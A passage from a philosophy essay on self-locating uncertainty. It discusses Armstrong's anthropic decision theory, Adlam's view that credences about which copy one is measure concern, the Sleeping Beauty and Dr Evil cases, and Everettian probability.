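The parallel with the veil fails when an agent already knows its position. A rich man may agree that he would have voted for higher taxes if he hadn't known he would be rich, and still vote against them. Rawls accepts that people in everyday life know their situation and can exploit it. He relies on a sense of justice, rather than self-interest, to stop them. He assumes that the parties have this sense and all know that they do, so they can trust one another to keep the agreement once the veil is gone. He says that someone who acts on this sense of justice is not an egoist.

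The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement can't bind anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the original position is meant to help us work out what follows from convictions about justice we already hold, not to create new obligations. This is a reasonable defence of Rawls, but it wouldn't persuade a copy that had no such convictions and cared only about its own pleasure. That copy could agree that it would have promised to give the two units away, but still keep the one unit.

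Armstrong argues that agents can ignore whether anyone actually made a plan. Suppose Beauty has forgotten everything before Monday, and someone offers to sell her those memories back just while she makes her decision. He thinks she shouldn't pay, because her past makes no difference to her options. He concludes that people the machine has just created should choose as they would if an earlier self had planned for them. But he uses this argument for agents who share a goal. If agents are selfish and know their positions, the same argument could equally lead them to ignore a plan that an earlier self did make.

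A deposit is different because it changes what the chooser stands to lose. If the earlier self left a deposit worth more than a unit, the choosing copy has a selfish reason to give the pleasure away. If she left only a promise, the copy needs some other reason to keep it, such as caring about keeping its word or caring about the other copy. To keep the promise for the other copy's sake, it would have to value that copy's pleasure more than half as much as its own.

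## Are probabilities about which copy one is only a measure of concern?

The Dr Evil case seemed to show that an agent can act on uncertainty about its position without caring about its copy. If Dr Evil is 50% confident that he is Dup, carrying on is worth ½b − ½t to him, where b is how good his plans are and t is how bad the torture is. But another man would do the same calculation if he gave half his concern to Dr Evil and half to Dup, and assumed that both would do whatever he decided.

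Since the two men would make the same decision at any stakes, a sceptic may deny that they differ at all. On this view, "I'm 50% confident that I'm Dup" means the same as "half of what I care about is what happens to Dup". No agent would then act only on uncertainty about its position, because that uncertainty would itself be a kind of concern. Armstrong and Adlam both make arguments that give this view some support.

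### Deciding without the disputed probabilities

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory does without credences about position. It uses only what halfers and thirders agree on, such as the odds of the coin, what the agent wants, and the fact that copies decide alike. Armstrong bases it on three principles:

- An agent can commit itself to a later decision, unless its later copy won't remember the commitment or wants something different.
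- How a problem came about doesn't matter. If the agents, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same, so is the right decision.
- If two situations allow the same combinations of decisions, and each combination is worth the same to every agent, the agents should decide the same way in both.

The last principle treats the copies' decisions as linked. A linking is a restriction on the combinations of decisions that agents could reach, and it is self-confirming if it comes true whenever they believe it. Identical agents who believe they will decide alike will do so. If they believed they would decide differently, they would all reason from that belief in the same way and decide alike anyway, which would make that linking false. An earlier forum post, *Anthropic Decision Theory III*, makes the stronger claim that copies with the same knowledge and preferences should decide as if a single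 agent controlled all their choices.

Take the coupon again, which costs £x and pays £1 on tails. Someone who adds up the copies' money counts one buyer's loss on heads and two buyers' gains on tails:

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1½x

She should pay up to £2/3. A selfless agent who wants the money for a cause does the same sum, because both gains on tails go to the cause. Someone who averages the copies' money counts the gain on tails only once, since each of the two people gains £(1 − x):

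½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x

She should pay up to £1/2.

### The same price for different reasons

We can't tell from these prices what the buyers believe about the coin. The table shows the most a buyer should pay, given her credence in tails and the number of coupons she counts when she works out what tails is worth.

| Credence in tails | Coupons she counts on tails | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
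| 1/2 (halfer) | One | £1/2 |
| 1/2 (halfer) | Two | £2/3 |
| 2/3 (thirder) | One | £2/3 |
| 2/3 (thirder) | Two | £4/5 |

Someone who pays £2/3 could be a halfer who cares about both people, or a thirder who thinks only about her own coupon.

This causes trouble for the Dutch book argument, a common defence of probabilities, which says that anyone with irrational credences will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose Sleeping Beauty is a halfer who follows the causal rule. On Sunday she buys a ticket for 15 that pays 30 on tails, and at each waking she buys Hitchcock's ticket, which costs 10 and pays 20 on heads. If the coin lands heads, she loses 15 and gains 10. If it lands tails, she gains 15 and loses 10 twice. Either way she loses 5 overall. An evidential halfer would refuse Hitchcock's ticket. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), which defends halfing,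 reports Briggs's point that such a set of bets guarantees Beauty a loss only if she is both a halfer and a causal decision theorist.

Armstrong's objection to betting arguments applies here too, because only someone who cares about both wakings would add the two losses of 10 together. He concludes that we can't determine Beauty's credence from her bets until we know whom she cares about, and that probability is therefore the wrong tool for these cases.

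He also shows how closely the effects of concern can match those of belief. If the buyer averages over the copies and n other people who get nothing from the coupon, the most she will pay is 2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n) pounds. That is 50p if there are no others and about 65p if there are ten, and it approaches £2/3 as n grows. A halfer who regarded herself as a random pick from the copies and the same n people would have a credence in tails of exactly 2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n) once she found that she was one of the copies.

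Armstrong's version of the Doomsday argument gives another example. The original argument says that humanity will probably end fairly soon, because we would be surprisingly early if most people were still to come. Suppose event X would ensure our survival, so that a trillion people would live in total instead of 100 billion, and event Y is unrelated to X. Each has a 50% chance. Someone who cares about the average welfare of everyone who will ever live prefers a coupon that pays £1 if Y happens to one that pays £1 if X happens, because £1 raises the average less when there are more people. The Y coupon is worth 5.5 times as much to her here. She bets as if she expected humanity to die out, although she thinks X and Y are equally likely.

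So bets alone don't reveal credences about position, but this problem isn't limited to copies. Suppose a man has to guess how a fair coin landed. If he correctly guesses heads, he gets $100, and if he correctly guesses tails, two strangers get $100 each. His guess will depend on how much he cares about the strangers, but nobody would conclude that he has no credence in heads, or that his credence is a measure of his concern. Armstrong has shown that we need to know what Beauty wants before we can work out her credences from her bets, but showing that she has no credences would take a further argument.

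### Candy bars

One critic tested Armstrong's theory on two problems. In both, a fair coin leads to one person on heads and two on tails, and a winning bet on tails earns a candy bar. In the first problem, each of the three positions has a probability of 1/3. In the second, the position on heads has a probability of 1/2 and each position on tails has 1/4. The table shows how much of a candy bar someone should pay for the bet if she wants as many candy bars as possible for herself, and how much Armstrong's theory recommends that the two altruists pay.

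| | Self-interested bettor | Averages over copies | Adds over copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First problem | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Second problem | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The theory uses only the coin, the people and the prizes. These are the same in both problems, so a given preference leads to the same price in both. No single preference earns a self-interested agent the most candy bars in both problems.

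A defender can ask how the probabilities could differ if everything else is the same. A halfer would accept the first set only if the coin had a 2/3 chance of landing tails, and averaging would then give the right price in both problems. A thirder would accept the second set only if the coin had a 1/3 chance of landing tails, and adding would then give the right price in both problems.

The critic stipulated a fair coin and suggested that the people might have further evidence. But the theory can use ordinary evidence. Suppose each person has a vague feeling about how long she has been awake, and it correctly indicates how the coin landed 75% of the time. If it indicates tails, someone who averages should pay up to 3/4 of a bar and someone who adds should pay up to 6/7. Those are the credences a halfer and a thirder would have in tails after taking the feeling into account.

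The objection therefore works only if two situations could be alike in every respect an outsider could describe and still require different credences about the coin. Halfers and thirders both deny this, so neither has much reason to press the objection.

### Credences that follow from goals

Adlam argues for the sceptical view more directly, by distinguishing two kinds of self-locating uncertainty. If a man wakes up without an alarm and wonders what time it is, the times he considers belong to different possible worlds, because in each world he woke up at just one time. His body determined when he woke, so he can base his credence on how long he usually sleeps. Adlam calls Dr Evil's uncertainty pure, because both of his possibilities belong to the same world and no physical process put him into one body instead of the other.

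In *Questioning Self-Location* (2026), Adlam summarises the argument with an imagined case. Researchers make seven duplicates of a woman, dye each one's hair a different colour of the rainbow, and destroy the original body. Before they look in a mirror, the duplicates bet on the colour of their own hair. If they want to win as much as possible between them, they should treat the colours as equally likely. But suppose they learn that the duplicate with red hair will die before she can enjoy her winnings. They might then want to benefit only the other six, in which case they should bet as if none of them had red hair.

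In general, the duplicates choose a strategy that they will all follow. If it wins Wᵢ for duplicate i, and they give her winnings a weight of cᵢ, they are trying to maximise

G = c₁W₁ + c₂W₂ + … + c₇W₇

A woman who wants to maximise her own expected winnings does the same sum with her credences in place of the weights. The best credences for achieving the duplicates' goal are therefore the weights, scaled to add up to 1. Once the duplicates have chosen the weights, nothing they could discover about the experiment would change these credences. An ordinary bet on a die is different, because you can't infer from wanting to win whether the die is loaded. Adlam concludes that pure self-locating credences "just record how much you care about your duplicates".

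The weights can be strange. In an example Adlam adapts from David Albert, five copies spend a year in comas. Researchers give them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and feed them in proportion. When they wake up, each bets on her own number. If they care about every copy equally, they should all bet on 1, because two of them will win. If they care about copies in proportion to their mass, and their masses are proportional to their numbers, they should bet on 10, because the winner will have 10/18 of the total mass. Adlam thinks practical rationality allows such weights. Practical rationality may rule out negative weights, which would lead the copies to accept bets that lose money for all of them.

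All this assumes that the duplicates are choosing a strategy for everyone and have to decide whose winnings matter. But an egoist has already decided that only her own winnings matter. She gives a weight of 1 to one duplicate and 0 to the other six, but doesn't know which duplicate has the 1. Adlam points out that she can't design a strategy that favours her over the others, since they are subjectively identical and will all adopt it. It doesn't follow that she cares about them, because if she follows the causal rule, she doesn't think of herself as choosing for them.

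Suppose the researchers are going to torture the duplicate with red hair, and each duplicate can buy a painkiller that works only on the person who takes it. Each duplicate has a reason to buy the painkiller because she may be the one with red hair. She can't make herself safer by deciding not to care about that duplicate.

Adlam can accept this. She grants that, from the first-person point of view, there is a further fact about what each duplicate will see, but she denies that rationality requires any particular credence about it. Her claim is weaker than the sceptic's because it allows an egoist to act on uncertainty about that fact.

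### What is left of Dr Evil's one half?

Elga would say that each of the seven duplicates should be 1/7 confident of having red hair, and that Dr Evil should be 1/2 confident of being Dup. Adlam compares Elga's principle with the older principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The older principle is open to Bertrand's paradox because its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities.

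Suppose someone drops a needle on a floor whose boards are as wide as the needle is long. If every angle is equally likely, the needle will cross a crack about 64% of the time. If instead every distance the needle could span across the boards is equally likely, it will do so 50% of the time. We can choose between these answers by finding out how the person drops the needle. Adlam says we can't do anything similar in a pure case, because no process decides which person you are.

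So we could divide the possibilities by person or, as in Albert's example, by mass. Suppose Dr Evil weighs 80 kg and his duplicate is a 1.5 kg brain in a vat. His credence in being the brain is 1/2 if we count people, but less than 2% if we count kilograms. If we count kilograms, he should surrender only if torture would be more than about 53 times as bad as his plans would be good.

David Builes defends counting people by arguing that the principle already specifies which possibilities to treat equally. Adlam replies that we could also adopt a "Die Principle" that gives every face of every die the same probability, but it would be wrong about loaded dice. Builes also argues that if someone favoured one of two positions, she would know that her twin, who has the same evidence, favoured it too, so the two would have to disagree about who was who. Adlam thinks this disagreement would show a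 mistake only if there were a uniquely rational credence.

Counting people still seems better than counting kilograms, because Dr Evil is asking which person he is. This doesn't prove that the two people deserve equal credence, any more than a die's six faces prove that it is fair. But Dr Evil has to use some credence, and 1/2 is a sensible default.

Adlam leaves people very free to choose these probabilities. Suppose you know that one of a thousand people with exactly your experiences is in a simulation. Adlam denies that you must be nearly certain you aren't simulated, even if you could be certain when none of them were. She says you could be certain then because your experiences weren't compatible with being simulated, and now they are. So Dr Evil could learn that 999 duplicates were facing torture and remain 99% confident that he was on the moon. This view would end the brain race that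 troubled Elga, but most people would find it hard to believe.

The sceptic's stronger claim has a worse result. Dr Evil doesn't care about Dup at all, so if his credence in being Dup only measured his concern for Dup, it would be zero and he would conclude that he was safe. Dup would reason the same way and reach the same conclusion, but the Force would torture him.

### Borrowing credences from ordinary cases

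Elga's argument for 1/2 uses a case called Coma, in which a coin with a 10% chance of heads determines whether Al or his duplicate wakes up. Adlam accepts that the man who wakes up should be 10% confident of heads, but she denies that anything follows about the case where both men wake up. In that case, each man's credence in heads, given that either it landed heads and he is Al or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, is just a ratio of his other credences. He may choose freely how confident to be that he is Al, so the ratio needn't be 10%.

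Azhar and colleagues also denied that the ratio had to be 10%, but they thought the man in Coma should adopt whatever it was. Adlam thinks he should say 10% regardless.

This can lose the men money. Suppose both have woken up and each is 90% confident that he is Al. The ratio is then 50%, so each should pay 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed heads. He gets a refund unless he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. Someone then tells each man whether he meets this condition, which exactly one of them always does. According to Adlam, the man who meets it should now be 10% confident of heads, so he should be willing to sell his ticket for 10p. However the coin landed, one of the men loses 40p. If each had started out 50% confident that he was Al, he would have paid only 10p for the ticket, and neither man would have lost anything.

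Adlam could answer that a guaranteed loss for one of two men is a problem only for someone who cares about both. But she still has to give up the usual rule for learning from evidence, on which the man would stay at 50%. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) similarly objects that "double halfers", who keep Beauty's credence in heads at 1/2 even after she learns that it is Monday, have to redefine conditional probability. Adlam thinks the double halfers are right about the Sleeping Beauty problem.

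Other recent work also suggests that unequal credences cause problems. In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) consider views that require some bias instead of equal credence. These views help with a sceptical problem about Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form by chance and usually last only a moment. If the universe contains huge numbers of them with experiences like ours, equal credence implies that we are probably Boltzmann brains. But Dogramaci and colleagues find that bias leads to puzzles about deferring to known chances and about reflection, the principle that your credences should match those you expect to have later. Adlam permits bias but doesn't require it, so these puzzles would affect only people who chose unequal credences.

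### Alice and her branches

Physicists and philosophers have the same dispute about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which goes back to Hugh Everett. On this interpretation, a measurement with two possible outcomes splits the world into two branches, each with its own copy of the experimenter. Each branch has a weight, the squared size of a quantity called its amplitude. Under the Born rule, physicists use this weight as the probability of the outcome. But if both outcomes happen, it's unclear what the weight is a probability of.

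Sebens and Carroll (2014) argue in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* that probability is a credence about which branch one is on. After a quantum measurement but before Alice looks at the result, there are two copies of her in the same state, and each can wonder which copy she is.

They don't think she should just count branches. In one of their cases, a device measures whether Alice's particle has spin up or spin down. If it is up, a second device measures Bob's particle. The first measurement produces two branches, each with a weight of 1/2. The second splits the "up" branch into two, each with a weight of 1/4, so there are now three branches. If Alice counted branches, her credence in "down" would drop from 1/2 to 1/3 because Bob's particle was measured. If she follows the Born rule, it stays at 1/2.

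Sebens and Carroll derive the rule from the principle that changing only the environment shouldn't affect one's credences about a local system. Their simplest argument involves two branches of equal weight and two detectors. One detector shows a heart or a diamond, and the other shows a club or a spade. At first, the heart is on the same branch as the club, and the diamond is with the spade. Someone then rewires the second detector so that the heart is with the spade and the diamond is with the club.

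The rewiring shouldn't change Alice's credence in the heart, because the second detector is only part of the first one's environment. The two set-ups also look the same if we consider only the second detector, so her credence in the spade should be the same in both. After the rewiring, the heart and the spade are on the same branch, so they must be equally probable. They must therefore have been equally probable before the rewiring, when they were on different branches, so each branch has probability 1/2.

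Adlam explains that Greaves proposed treating the weights as a "caring measure" instead. Before the measurement, Alice knows that one of her successors will see "up" and another will see "down". The weights are how much she should care about each. Suppose that in the three-branch case she can buy a ticket that pays £1 to any successor who sees "down". She should pay up to 50p whether she uses the weights as credences or as degrees of concern.

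The two accounts can apply at different times. Sebens and Carroll agree that if Alice knows the relevant physics, she has nothing to be uncertain about before the measurement. X was in a similar position before the computer copied her in the simulation game. After the copying, a player looking at the screen doesn't know who she is, and neither does Alice after the measurement until she looks at the result. So someone could accept Greaves's view about Alice's choices before the split and still accept that she is uncertain after it.

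If the weights only measure concern, it is harder to explain how an experimental result can be evidence for or against a theory. Suppose an experimenter sees a result to which quantum theory gives a tiny weight. The theory implies that somebody sees it, so it's unclear why seeing it should count against the theory. Adlam accepts that pure self-locating credences can't be used to test theories. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) goes further and argues that there is no viable way to derive the probabilities in the many-worlds interpretation, and probably none in other self-locating cases either.

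*The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) defends the Everett interpretation and suggests that in a quantum universe almost all our beliefs, except those about fundamental physics, are about where we are in a branching reality. If that is right, Adlam's argument applies to far more than duplicates and simulations. Someone who accepted both views would have to say that rationality hardly constrains our credences about tomorrow's weather.

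Even if Sebens and Carroll are right about branches, their argument doesn't settle Dr Evil's case, because physics gives each branch a weight but gives none to Dr Evil or Dup. They need a stronger version of their principle to show that ordinary copies deserve equal credence. Adlam objects to the original version too. She says that you can't use symmetries in the process that creates all the copies to work out which copy you are, since that process didn't place you in one of them.

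### Telling belief from concern

One reason to distinguish credence from concern is that credence changes when you learn something about who you are. Wei Dai's egoist wanted the choosing copy to give the pleasure away until she learned that she was that copy. The simpler explanation is that she found out which copy would benefit, though a sceptic could say that her concern happened to shift at that moment.

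Incomplete evidence is less helpful. Suppose a nurse tells Al and his duplicate their names but gets each one wrong 10% of the time. A man who was 50% confident that he was Al becomes 90% confident when he hears "Al". Pressing his button then has an expected value of (0.9 × −£4) + (0.1 × £10), or −£2.60, so he shouldn't press. A man who cared equally about both and chose a policy for both in advance would also choose not to press after hearing "Al".

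When the copies share all their evidence, that evidence can't determine what probabilities they should start with. A man who began 99% confident that he was Al would be about 99.9% confident after hearing the nurse, and he would have followed the rules of probability just as carefully.

Credences can also be accurate or inaccurate. Suppose each man has credence q that he is Al, and we measure his error by the squared distance between his credence and the truth. Al's error is (1 − q)² and the duplicate's is q². The total is lowest, at 0.5, when q is 1/2. When q is 0.9, the total is 0.82.

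Adlam asks whose accuracy we want. If we gave Al's error nine times as much weight as the duplicate's, the best credence in being Al would be 0.9. The Sleeping Beauty problem raises the same difficulty: Beauty's best credence in tails is 2/3 if we add up her errors at the two tails wakings, but 1/2 if we average them. Accuracy therefore supports equal credence only if we give the two men equal weight.

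That assumption is easier to defend for accuracy than for money. Nobody has to care whether the duplicate gets rich. But if a man wants to know whether he is Al or the duplicate, a method that works well for Al and badly for the duplicate is no use to him unless he already knows that he is Al. Adlam allows that there may be an epistemic obligation to consider everyone, even if there is no practical one.

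People also make predictions when nothing is at stake. Suppose one of the seven duplicates walks up to a mirror. She hasn't bet on her hair colour, doesn't care what it is, and doesn't care about the other six. She can still expect not to see red hair, and be surprised if she does. Concern for the others can't explain this expectation. The forum post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* considers the view that such beliefs are reasonable only because of the actions they lead to, and finds the objections based on that view unconvincing. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* likewise derives credences from information and conditional probability instead of bets.

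This is good evidence that the duplicate has a belief about her position, but it doesn't show that her credence in red must be 1/7. If six of the seven had red hair, most of us would expect to see red in the mirror. Adlam could call that expectation natural without calling it compulsory. Looking in the mirror wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the duplicate would learn her hair colour but not how confident she should have been beforehand.
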